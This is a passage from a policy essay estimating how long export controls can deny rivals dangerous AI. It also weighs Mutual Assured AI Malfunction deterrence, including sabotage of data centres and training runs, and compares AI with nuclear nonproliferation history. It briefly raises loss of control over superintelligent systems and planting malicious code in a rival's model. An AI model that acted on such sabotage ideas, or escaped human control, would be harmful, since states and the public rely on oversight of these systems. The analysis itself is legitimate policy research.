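Small clusters may also gain less from better methods than large ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) examines how far advances carry over between low and high compute, and whether export controls could keep a rival from using some innovations at scale. Gundlach and colleagues account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale between 2012 and 2023, compared with the 22,000-fold gain usually quoted. Over those eleven years, the smaller gain averages at most 1.5-fold a year, instead of 2.5-fold. If supply were frozen, a 100-fold gap would last more than eleven years at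 the slower rate and about five at the faster one.

The slower rate would matter much less for a project with 10²⁷ FLOP. Ho and colleagues also thought that the requirement might fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, though their data could not test this.

### The unknown threshold

F₀ matters more than any of these corrections. The table keeps K₀ at 10²⁷ FLOP and varies the requirement. The slow column uses a = 2 and g = 1.3, the middle column a = 3 and g = 2, and the fast column a = 10 and g = 2.5.

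| Compute the dangerous system needs today | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | already past | already past | already past |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 2.4 years | 1.3 years | 0.7 years |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 4.8 years | 2.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 10³¹ FLOP | 9.6 years | 5.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 10³⁵ FLOP | 19 years | 10 years | 5.7 years |

The top row is the rough figure for the human brain, and the bottom row is the upper bound from Epoch AI's Direct Approach. If supply stayed frozen and the requirement fell only 1.57-fold a year, as in the Dwarkesh Podcast team's small models, the requirement in the bottom row would take 41 years to fall to the level of supply.

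People who agree that compute matters still disagree widely within this range. In the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, the author defends a median of 10³² FLOP, with 2023 methods, for AI powerful enough to transform the economy. A commenter thinks about 2×10²⁹ FLOP, four orders of magnitude above GPT-4, is more reasonable. Three years of threefold annual improvement bring those figures down to about 4×10³⁰ and 7×10²⁷ today. In the middle case, the higher figure gives a window of 4.6 years and the lower gives 1.1 years.

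The rate of improvement affects both the current requirement and how quickly it will fall from here. If the requirement has been falling tenfold a year since 2023, the author's median has already dropped to 10²⁹, and at that pace denial would last 1.5 years.

### Ranges instead of single values

Suppose F₀ is between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP, so the gap is a factor of 10 to 10,000. Assume the requirement falls by a factor of 2 to 10 each year. The low end matches the bottom of the 2 to 6 range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the high end is Epoch AI's best guess. Assume also that the project's compute grows by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5 each year. The upper figure is the worldwide growth rate of computing power in newly sold AI chips since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and a denied state would find it hard to match.

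With every input at its least favourable end for denial, the window is about nine months. At the other end it is 9.6 years. Values near the middle (a gap of 300, a = 4.5 and g = 1.8) give 2.7 years. Changing one input at a time from there shows which of them matter:

- the gap, from 10 to 10,000, moves the window from 1.1 to 4.4 years
- the yearly fall in the requirement, from 10-fold down to 2-fold, moves it from 2.0 to 4.5 years
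- the growth of compute, from 2.5-fold down to 1.3-fold, moves it from 2.4 to 3.2 years

The growth of Chinese compute, which export controls affect most directly, has the smallest effect on the estimate. This ranking depends on the range assumed for each input, and the range for the gap is narrow compared with how much people disagree about AGI.

The window is finite under all of these assumptions, because a × g is above 1 in each. Even if the rival's usable compute halved every year, a 100-fold gap would close in about eleven years with the requirement falling threefold annually. The formula cannot give a date, even with better measurements of chip output and algorithmic progress, because the compute requirement is too uncertain. If a and g were known to be exactly 3 and 2, requirements from 10²⁴ to 10³⁵ FLOP would still put the end of denial anywhere from several years ago to ten years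 from now.

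## Why outsiders struggle to stop a state's domestic builders

Once a laboratory in a denied state has enough chips to train a dangerous system, refusing to sell it more no longer helps. Someone has to stop the project itself, which requires knowing that it exists, finding out where it is, having legal power over it, and having the means to shut it down and keep it shut. Step 5 of the argument is that only the government of the territory can meet all four requirements.

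### What it takes to stop a project

A government learns about most domestic projects without looking for them. Companies register, file accounts, apply for permits and advertise for staff, and the government can order them to report large training runs. If it suspects a company has left something out, it can question employees under threat of prosecution.

Foreign governments rely on published papers, procurement records, intercepted messages and spies. These sources can mislead them even about a company that is hiding nothing. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model developed with much less hardware than American companies used for their leading models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Yet DeepSeek had published a detailed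 account of the underlying model weeks before.

Officials can locate a project at home by checking building permits, grid connections and customs records, and by asking data-centre operators who their customers are. Outsiders have satellite images, which show a large data centre's cooling equipment and substation but not whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. AI Frontiers gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is in fact preparing a national cloud service.

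The difference in legal power between a home government and a foreign one is much larger. A home government can revoke a licence, search a building, seize computers and arrest people. A foreign government can impose sanctions, which cut a laboratory off from suppliers, banks and customers abroad. Sanctions hurt a laboratory that still needs something from abroad, but by the date in step 4 it already has the chips it needs. A 2021 Chinese law also lets firms sue anyone who carries out foreign sanctions against them.

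Keeping a project shut requires people on site. The state's own officials can seize the hardware and the copies of the model, station an inspector in the building, and watch where the engineers go next. A foreign intelligence service may know more about the project than the local police do, and it may manage to damage the equipment, but it cannot stay to prevent repairs.

None of these powers guarantees success. Step 5 says only that nobody else is in a position to do the job.

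### What Beijing already controls

China has used powers of this kind on its AI companies since 2022, though for other purposes. Since March of that year, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has required companies to file recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion. Since August 2023, companies must also complete a security assessment and a filing before offering the public a chatbot or similar service that could sway opinion. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the filing. Officials can demand details of a model's training data and algorithms. A February 2024 technical standard requires models to refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions they should not answer.

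Beijing can therefore make hundreds of AI services register, hand over technical information and change their behaviour before launch. But these rules apply when a company offers a service to the public in China, and the 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without doing so. A laboratory could train a dangerous model for its own use without having to file anything. The rules also don't limit training compute. The standard's list of 31 risks mostly concerns political content, discrimination, business ethics and personal rights, so a model that passed could still help someone build a weapon.

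Rules on energy use apply more directly to data centres. Measures from 2023 require officials to review new construction projects that will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly what 400 H100s consume running all year with their servers and cooling. The measures exempt projects that involve state secrets, which leaves out the military projects that would worry foreigners most.

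China also places few limits on surveillance at home, and its leading AI firms must assist the government whenever it asks, according to AI Frontiers. These close ties to the state make Chinese laboratories harder for American spies to penetrate. American laboratories are easier targets because their security is lax and they operate in an open society. Beijing may therefore know more about American projects than Washington knows about Chinese ones, but neither government has the power to close data centres in the other's country.

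### How the target shrinks

Outsiders have the best chance of stopping very large projects. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at half its 8-bit peak would take about four months to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how many H100s would be needed to reach the same capability in the same time if the compute requirement fell threefold a year. It assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling. The last column is ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute available to Chinese companies, 2.8 million H100-equivalents, divided by the cluster size.

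| Years from now | Chips needed | Power | What the site could be | Clusters that China's present compute could fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 140 MW | A campus with its own substation | 28 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 16 MW | One data-centre building | 250 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1.7 MW | One hall in a data centre | 2,300 |
| 6 | 140 | 0.2 MW | A few racks | 20,000 |

Gundlach and colleagues found that small clusters gain less from better methods than large ones, so the conditions in the later rows may take longer to arrive. The last column also overstates the number of sites, since it counts rented chips abroad and assumes that owners could regroup their chips at will. Even so, an analyst with satellite images might identify most of the 28 possible sites in the first row but would have little hope of identifying most of the thousands in the third.

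Smaller clusters are harder for the home government to find too. Built as a new project, the cluster in the third row would use about 15 million kilowatt-hours a year and need an energy review, while the cluster in the last row would use less than 2 million and not need one. But officials would still have access to chip sales records, data-centre customer lists and staff, which foreign satellites can't provide. Clusters that small would also be a problem for inspectors under any joint regime.

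### China as a supplier to other countries

Beijing's cooperation also matters once Chinese factories make AI chips in quantity. A company in Malaysia or Brazil that wants a large cluster today has to buy mostly American-designed chips, so Washington can attach conditions to the sale. When the company can buy Huawei's Ascend chips instead, those conditions restrain it only if Beijing sets similar ones. The two governments then have to agree on what a third country may build, and either can weaken those limits by offering chips on looser terms.

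This is mostly a future problem, since Huawei cannot yet meet demand at home, but even small quantities would matter. One percent of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would be enough for almost twelve clusters of 750 H100s, the size at which the US starts requiring a licence for remote use.

Washington does claim some authority over Chinese chips. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that anyone using Ascend chips might be breaking American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. Foreign buyers have reason to heed the warning as long as they need American chips or customers, but that reason weakens as Chinese chips improve.

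A country's companies can also supply finished models to people abroad. Leading Chinese firms increasingly release theirs openly, as AI Frontiers notes, and OpenAI has released open models too. If a company published a dangerous model, people anywhere could run it on a few chips, and chip export controls could not undo the release. Only the government with authority over the company could forbid the release beforehand.

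### Threats in place of consent

A foreign government that cannot arrest a laboratory's engineers might still be able to threaten the government that can. The best-known proposal for this is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect nuclear-armed states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that aims at dominance through superintelligence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

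The reasoning starts from rivals' fear of a state that alone had superintelligence. That state might invent weapons fast enough to overpower them, perhaps even to disarm their nuclear forces, and they could not trust its promises not to. They would also be in danger if it lost control of the system. So they would act before the project was finished, beginning with covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and power supplies, and finally wider hostilities. A government that expected this would have little reason to start the project.

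Mutual assured destruction threatens revenge after an attack, whereas MAIM, despite its similar name, threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) therefore reject objections that judge MAIM as if it relied on retaliation. The original MAIM paper also keeps export controls as one part of a wider strategy.

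Either side could be the attacker under this scheme, but much of the debate casts China in that role because the United States leads in AI. Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of that debate, breaks the argument into three claims. He thinks it about 70 percent likely that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thinks it about 60 percent likely that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, about 60 percent likely that the United States would back down. Although he finds the logic strong, his estimates imply only about a 25 percent chance that all three claims hold. These figures are one researcher's judgment.

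### Recognising the moment to strike

A threat to strike needs a trigger that both sides understand. Hendrycks's example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is the last point at which anyone could react, because little time may remain between the start of such research and a decisive weapon. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. An earlier line would also cover ordinary commercial work, since a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too.

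Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is limited because an attacker can guess that blacking out a country crosses the line, while a laboratory that trains a somewhat better programming model has no such clue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can keep talking, and that early, limited sabotage would show the other side where the line is.

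Even a clear line is useless if the rival cannot tell when someone has crossed it. AI Frontiers argues that the chips and data centres outsiders can count are an unreliable guide to progress, because new algorithms may matter as much. The rival would have to watch many laboratories at once, and spies who monitor a project can also steal from it, which gives the state running it a reason to shut them out. Barnett and Scher argue that security at AI laboratories would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival states to follow the work and sabotage it.

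*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it would need the inspections to detect. Threatening other assets could avoid this problem, but that would be ordinary blackmail between great powers. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defence of MAIM against doing nothing, but it doesn't show that an outsider can detect violations well enough without the other government's help.

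### Whether sabotage would stop anything

Some critics doubt that attacks would do more than slow a project. Developers watch a training run closely and save copies as they go, so MIRI expects they could return to the last good copy after tampering. Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, likely affected only 11 percent of those it could have hit. In the war games that MIRI's author had seen, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly.

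In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The table above already shows hundreds of possible sites after two years. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the owner can rebuild a destroyed data centre, move the training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground.

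Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are much easier to attack than that. The largest data centres cost billions and give off so much heat that companies cannot easily bury them, and protecting them would take time and money away from research. Their supply chains are also fragile. Delaney adds that China could sabotage an American training run without destroying anything, by planting malicious code in it or merely claiming to have done so. The American military might then not trust the model with anything important.

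These replies fit the present, when a leading model needs a vast cluster. Barnett and Scher likewise expect large training runs to be relatively easy to sabotage. But the replies become weaker as the computing requirement falls, for the same reason that export controls do. Missiles and computer worms are of little use against a few server racks that nobody has located.

### Escalation between nuclear powers

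An attack on a data centre is also an attack on a state that may have nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat to attack would be a bluff. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which generally favours deterrence, warns that if projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of ballistic missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

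In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's laboratories closely and is likely to misread what it finds. They also doubt that the threat gives a rival enough reason to stop, because a state loses its project whether it halts the work or is attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a rival determined to continue would still have to spend heavily on protection, and would reveal its intentions if it also refused every demand for inspection and negotiation. They maintain that the race itself creates the danger of war and that an agreed series of escalating responses would reduce it.

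RAND researchers have proposed strategies that would instead protect AI projects from foreign attack. Mazarr would have Washington and Beijing promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would have the United States disperse, hide and harden its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry and does not aim to restrict the pace of progress. Such measures would make a surprise attack less tempting. But if both countries adopted them, they would also protect a reckless laboratory in either one, leaving only its own government able to stop it.

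### Participation under pressure

Suppose the threat works, and the Chinese government, fearing for its data centres and perhaps more, tells its laboratories to stop short of the dangerous level and checks that they obey. China is then participating as step 6 defines it, because it has restrained its own builders, with the foreign threat as the motive. MIRI similarly describes MAIM as a plan to limit AI at home and coerce rivals into doing the same. Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence an "organic pathway toward cooperation" and expect pressure to bring reluctant states into arrangements that benefit both sides.

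The objection is right that nonproliferation does not require the rival to join gladly or sign a treaty between equals, because a credible threat could also make it take part. A frightened government can police its companies as effectively as a willing one, but it has more reason to cheat and run a hidden project, so the threatening state needs more inspection. Delaney also thinks that the pressure would have to apply to both states. An attacker that kept racing would invite escalation, while one that offered to slow its own AI development would make it easier for the other side to back down.

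To use force instead of relying on a rival government's cooperation, outsiders would have to keep destroying its projects. Against China or the United States, this would mean repeatedly attacking a nuclear power for as long as the danger lasted, with more targets each year. Outsiders might get away with bombing the only large data centre in a small state that has no nuclear weapons or powerful friends, as states have when they bombed reactors. Some supporters of a universal regime want this as a last resort. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, wrote that members of an international moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Step 5 is therefore strongest for the great powers and weaker for everyone else, at least while clusters are large enough to find.

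An outsider might also avoid the problem by becoming dominant enough to enforce its rules everywhere. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could neutralise all of a rival's nuclear weapons, since dozens of warheads might survive. And a state can become that dominant only by building the system that step 1 treats as too dangerous for a careless builder. This might appeal to someone who fears Chinese control of superintelligence but trusts an American laboratory to keep it under control, though it offers nothing to someone who doubts that anyone can control it.

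Threats also reach only governments. If Beijing does not know about a small group training a dangerous model, threatening Beijing stops the group only if Beijing then finds it. The government would have to search its own territory, using records and police that outsiders lack. In the discussion under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM accepts part of this. He thinks a state could threaten to attack a large underground data centre without anyone's agreement. But he writes that as AI development needs less centralised compute, some of the conditions that keep projects open to sabotage will need "mutual buy-in from relevant parties".

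## What nuclear history shows about supplier controls and rival cooperation

To limit the spread of nuclear weapons, the United States and its allies spent decades withholding nuclear technology from states they distrusted. The United States also worked with the Soviet Union to keep other countries from getting these weapons, even though the two were preparing for nuclear war with each other.

### How centrifuges outran export controls

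A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons makers usually want more than 90 percent. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier, unwanted isotope drifts toward the wall. The gas left nearer the centre is only slightly enriched, so engineers connect thousands of centrifuges and pass the gas from one to the next.

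Before the centrifuge, uranium enrichment was a project for great powers. Early efforts used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, whom Milan (2025) quotes in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*. By the 1960s, a centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year could have fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

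Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concluded from the history of twenty countries that nearly any state can now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or parts that export controls could stop. According to his chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), seventeen of the twenty countries started with small, simple machines, and fourteen developed them without foreign assistance to a level suitable for making weapons. Groups of 10 to 20 engineers typically built a prototype in one or two years. Programmes with known dates took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to get a design ready for mass production.

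The early British and American teams never had more than 15 technical staff, and they used metalworking equipment like that in a college machine shop today. Each had a design ready for mass production in about 15 months. The slowest independent programme, Australia's, took almost six years but never employed more than six people. The British programme hired unskilled workers, including milkmen, to make parts on an assembly line for its first pilot plant.

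Kemp estimates that about 5,000 basic centrifuges can produce 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one simple implosion bomb. A German firm offered such machines in 1959 for $235 each, or about $1,800 in 2012 money, so 5,000 would cost about $9 million. The building, pipes and controls might cost more than the centrifuges. He estimates that a whole plant in 2014 could cost as little as $20 million.

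The centrifuge design spread much as better AI methods do. Soviet scientists and captured Germans and Austrians perfected it in 1953. One of the prisoners, Gernot Zippe, later rebuilt the centrifuge in the United States, and the US government published his reports between 1958 and 1960. It then persuaded Western research programmes to classify their work, but the reports were already circulating. Most of the later programmes relied on them, so "without foreign assistance" means a country had no foreign engineers or supplied parts, not that it invented the centrifuge itself.

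The nuclear case therefore supports step 3 of the argument, that the denied state's own capacity grows. Kemp wrote, in a passage quoted by Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), that the technology needed for nuclear weapons had "remained static" while countries' abilities had steadily grown. He thinks access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. But most of the countries in his sample succeeded, so the sample can't show how many others gave up or never tried because controls made the work look too hard.

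### What foreign purchases gave away

Buying centrifuge parts abroad leaves evidence that a state may avoid by making its own. A centrifuge plant also gives off little heat or radiation for satellites or sensors to detect. The table, drawn from Kemp's chapter, shows how long some programmes went undetected.

| Country | Start of the centrifuge effort | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
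| Soviet Union | First plant opened in 1957 | 34 years later, when Russia told the United States |
| China | 1961 | Unclear for almost two decades, despite a tip in the 1970s |
| Iraq | 1980s | 1991, when Iraq told inspectors after the Gulf War |
| Libya | Not stated | After about 16 years |
| Iran | About 1985 | By January 1991 |

Libya and Iran bought centrifuge designs from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had stolen them from a Dutch contractor. Western intelligence was watching Khan, so his customers were easier to find. The drawings he sold them were incomplete and described an advanced machine that was hard to make. Kemp thinks Pakistan itself would probably have moved faster with a simpler design of its own.

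Export controls can help even when they fail to keep a technology from a state, because they push buyers toward dealers whom spies can follow. This benefit shrinks as the state becomes self-sufficient. Similarly, American officials would see less of Chinese AI projects that moved from rented chips to domestic ones.

### Why most capable states stopped

Technology is not the main barrier to nuclear weapons, since many countries that mastered centrifuges, including Italy, Sweden, Australia and Japan, do not have them. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that most such states seem satisfied with being able to build a weapon if they ever need one. Many also value their economic and security ties with the United States more than a bomb, especially if nobody threatens them, and the stigma attached to nuclear weapons further discourages them. The remaining technical barrier is running a research programme,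 which Libya's government could not do and Iraq's possibly could not either.

He therefore wants governments to address the insecurity and desire for status that lead states to seek nuclear weapons. His evidence fits step 6 of the argument, because a state that can build nuclear weapons will go without them only if its government chooses to. But outsiders can influence that choice. American pressure helped stop the weapons programmes of Taiwan and South Korea, which both depended on the United States for their defence, but it failed with Pakistan.

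Bell (2023) argues that the conditions behind past nonproliferation successes are declining, so the United States will have to "pay more" for deals and will find them harder to uphold.

### Why two enemies worked together

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, grew out of drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated with each other. It let both countries keep their nuclear weapons, along with Britain, France and China, which had also already tested them. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they got a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five nuclear states would negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

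India, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1975, the Soviet Union joined the United States and other exporters in London for the first meetings of what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Members agreed on common conditions for nuclear sales, so that a buyer refused by one could not simply turn to another. An American official who had worked on the policy told Kemp that a Brazilian programme was the main reason for the group, and that India's test mostly helped conclude talks already under way.

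The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain this cooperation in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). Scholars had described the NPT either as a grand bargain, in which most states willingly give up nuclear weapons because others do too, or as a cartel, in which the superpowers force weaker states to give them up. Coe and Vaynman use a game-theoretic model to argue that the regime needs both willing compliance and coercion. Some states will comply only if coerced, which requires the superpowers to cooperate. But the superpowers can coerce only a few states, so most must comply willingly.

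The United States and the Soviet Union gained from cooperating because nuclear weapons weakened their control over their own allies. Both learned this early, when France, with its own bomb, pursued an independent policy in NATO and China broke with Moscow. Each superpower therefore wanted its allies to stay non-nuclear, but pressing them took money, security guarantees and goodwill. If Washington alone had pressed its allies, Moscow could have courted the resentful ones while letting its own acquire nuclear weapons. Maddux (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews by historians and political scientists, summarises the argument that the superpowers colluded both to share the burden of enforcement and to avoid exploitation by each other.

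Joint enforcement also makes voluntary restraint easier, because a country that expects the superpowers to stop its neighbours from getting the bomb has less reason to want one. One of the reviewers in Maddux's collection notes that this expectation is crucial to the bargain.

Each superpower worked mainly to restrain its own allies and clients. Both bribed and threatened some of their clients into signing the NPT. Moscow generally required allies with Soviet-built reactors to send back the spent fuel, from which they could have extracted plutonium. The superpowers also sometimes shared information. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa appeared to be preparing a nuclear test, and Western governments pressed South Africa not to go ahead.

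Coe and Vaynman tested their theory with data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the NPT or broke its rules. They conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the regime substantially reduced proliferation. More than thirty states have explored nuclear weapons, and nine have them. That comparison alone doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the regime rather than to alliances, expense or lack of interest.

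The historian Leopoldo Nuti, writing in Maddux's collection, thinks their account neglects the wider Cold War. In his view, the Soviet Union was mainly worried about a nuclear-armed West Germany, and the two sides came to terms because by then neither could win a war. He adds that both governments put strategic priorities ahead of nonproliferation when the two clashed. Pakistan is the clearest example. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, admitted that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

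Competition between suppliers can also undo a joint policy. Gheorghe argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that without a cartel, more suppliers enter the market and buyers can play them off against each other. The United States and the Soviet Union prevented this, but she thinks the conditions that allowed them to may be eroding. Huawei could bring the same competition to AI chips if it exported them in large numbers. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, warns that competition among the United States, China and Russia is already weakening the nuclear regime.

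### Making each state police its own territory

The exposure of Khan's network in 2003 and 2004 showed a gap in these arrangements. The NPT binds governments, but Khan's suppliers were private businesspeople in several countries, some of which had no law against what they were doing. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States also feared that terrorists would acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In April 2004 the UN Security Council, including Russia and China, unanimously adopted Resolution 1540.

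The resolution requires every state to outlaw attempts by private groups to acquire such weapons, to secure the materials on its territory, and to control its borders and exports. It binds all UN members, including Pakistan, India and Israel, which never joined the NPT. This is the closest legal precedent for step 5, since the Council ordered each government to find and stop hidden private projects on its territory.

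States have carried out the resolution unevenly. Nearly all have sent at least one report on their laws to the Council's 1540 committee, but passing a law is easier than training customs officers to enforce it, and the committee has no power to inspect or punish. When the Council extended the committee's mandate for ten years in 2022, it called full implementation a long-term task. Kemp notes that not all countries have "catch-all" controls, which let officials block ordinary goods they suspect are for a weapon. Smugglers can hide the real buyer behind a front company. The resolution deals with private groups and trade, so it does little to stop a government from building its own centrifuges.

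### When denial or attack worked

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. According to Kemp, the attack seems to have strengthened Iraq's ambitions and pushed it toward developing centrifuges, which outsiders failed to notice. Inspectors found and dismantled the programme only after Iraq's defeat in 1991, when the Security Council forced Iraq to admit them. Force eventually kept Iraq from getting a bomb because winning the war let outsiders send in inspectors, rather than because Israel had destroyed the reactor.

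Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in 2007 is a better case for sabotage. North Korea is thought to have supplied the reactor, and Syria could not rebuild it alone. Kemp infers that bombing can end a programme that depends on a foreign supplier, but that a homegrown one will probably survive unless the attack also kills most of the engineers. By this reasoning, China's AI industry would be a poor target, since it has many engineers and a growing supply of its own chips.

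Libya never had a successful centrifuge programme, before or after Khan's help, and gave up its effort in 2003 in exchange for major sanctions relief and better relations with the West. Sanctions evidently gave Washington something to offer, but the Libyan government still had to open its sites and hand over the equipment. Such a deal may be harder to make again because Western countries helped rebels overthrow that government in 2011. Kemp lists American support for the Arab Spring uprisings among the events that could make other states rethink the value of nuclear weapons.

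Iran provides the strongest evidence that denying a country nuclear technology can delay its program for a long time. Iran's first production centrifuge, based on the design Khan sold, achieved at most 40 percent of its rated output. Foreign governments obstructed Iran's purchases, and the Stuxnet worm damaged some of its centrifuges. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States, Russia and China, to limit enrichment and accept close inspection. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

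When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, about forty years after the programme began, Iran had still not built a weapon. Iran then restricted inspections, which made it harder for outsiders to find out what had survived. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Mallaby mentions another war in Iran that was affecting energy and food prices. The delays to the programme were real, but further action was needed after each one.

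This record is a reason to be cautious about claiming that denial has ended. Gregory Jones, another contributor to Sokolski's book, argued in 2014 that other countries already had to accept Iran's capability. Kemp thought nearly any state could build centrifuges in secret. Yet no new country is known to have built a bomb between North Korea's first test in 2006 and the 2025 strikes on Iran. A government with enough equipment may still not build a weapon for many years if it hesitates or outsiders keep interfering.

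Stopping a weapons programme by force also depends on judging its progress correctly. Bas and Coe model a state that develops a weapon while a rival has imperfect information about its progress. Without a deal, the rival waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. Because the rival can misjudge the moment, it sometimes fails to attack before the weapon is finished and sometimes starts a preventive war by mistake. States that threatened to sabotage rivals' AI projects, as some have proposed, could make the same mistakes.

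### Where the comparison breaks down

Inspectors can weigh fissile material, and a first-generation implosion bomb needs about 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium whoever builds it. Producing that much in a year takes 5,000 basic centrifuges, and that number does not change. In AI, better methods reduce the equipment needed. If the number of centrifuges needed had fallen threefold a year, the rate in the older estimate for AI training compute, one machine could have replaced the 5,000 within eight years. Nuclear denial weakened mainly because more states learned to make the equipment. Denial in AI weakens for that reason and also because less equipment is needed.

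Counting has not made nuclear inspection reliable either. Patrick Roberts, also writing in Sokolski's book, examined the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity. The IAEA appeared to meet its formal targets for timely detection in all four, but it caught the violation only in North Korea.

AI is easier to control than nuclear technology only in its hardware. A college machine shop can make parts for a basic centrifuge, but no workshop can make an advanced chip, and China has spent decades and vast sums trying to catch up. Large training runs are also hard to hide. Belfield projects that a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would use tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power. This advantage lasts only while the dangerous capability needs a run that large.

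The superpowers also had the advantage of already possessing the weapon they denied to others. The NPT required little of them, since it let them keep their arsenals and preserved their shared advantage. China, which first tested a bomb in 1964, joined only in 1992, as a recognised nuclear-armed state. In AI, a treaty to stop short of superintelligence would require Washington and Beijing to give up a technology that neither has yet, though each fears the other will get it. The nuclear precedent is closer to proposals such as Mallaby's, for the two countries to jointly restrict openly released models everywhere, than to a halt in their own laboratories.

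The Cold War offers a more modest example of cooperation between rivals. On the same podcast, McGuire, who formerly worked on nuclear arms control, recalls quiet cooperation with the Russians on permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a warhead. Each side benefited if the other's weapons were secure against theft or a rogue officer. Rivals might likewise share methods for keeping AI systems under control, but cooperating on the locks did not require either superpower to give up any warheads.

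AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. In the 1970s the United States stopped extracting plutonium from spent fuel and discouraged other countries from doing it. Several countries then dropped plans for extraction plants. Kemp attributes this partly to economics, since extraction made no economic sense for civilian power and countries gave up little by forgoing it. Enrichment is harder to ban because most reactors need enriched fuel, so a state can plausibly claim that its plant is peaceful. AI resembles enrichment, but states would give up far more by abstaining, since the chips and methods that could produce a dangerous system also produce ordinary commercial ones.

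AI's civilian uses may help enforcement in one way. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that a state caught breaking the rules is more likely to comply if it can deny having broken them, because its leaders then avoid humiliation at home. A government that had secretly supported a dangerous AI project could likewise close it and call it a failed commercial venture. Inspectors would have to let that explanation stand while verifying that the project had ended.

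## Whether a delay would be enough

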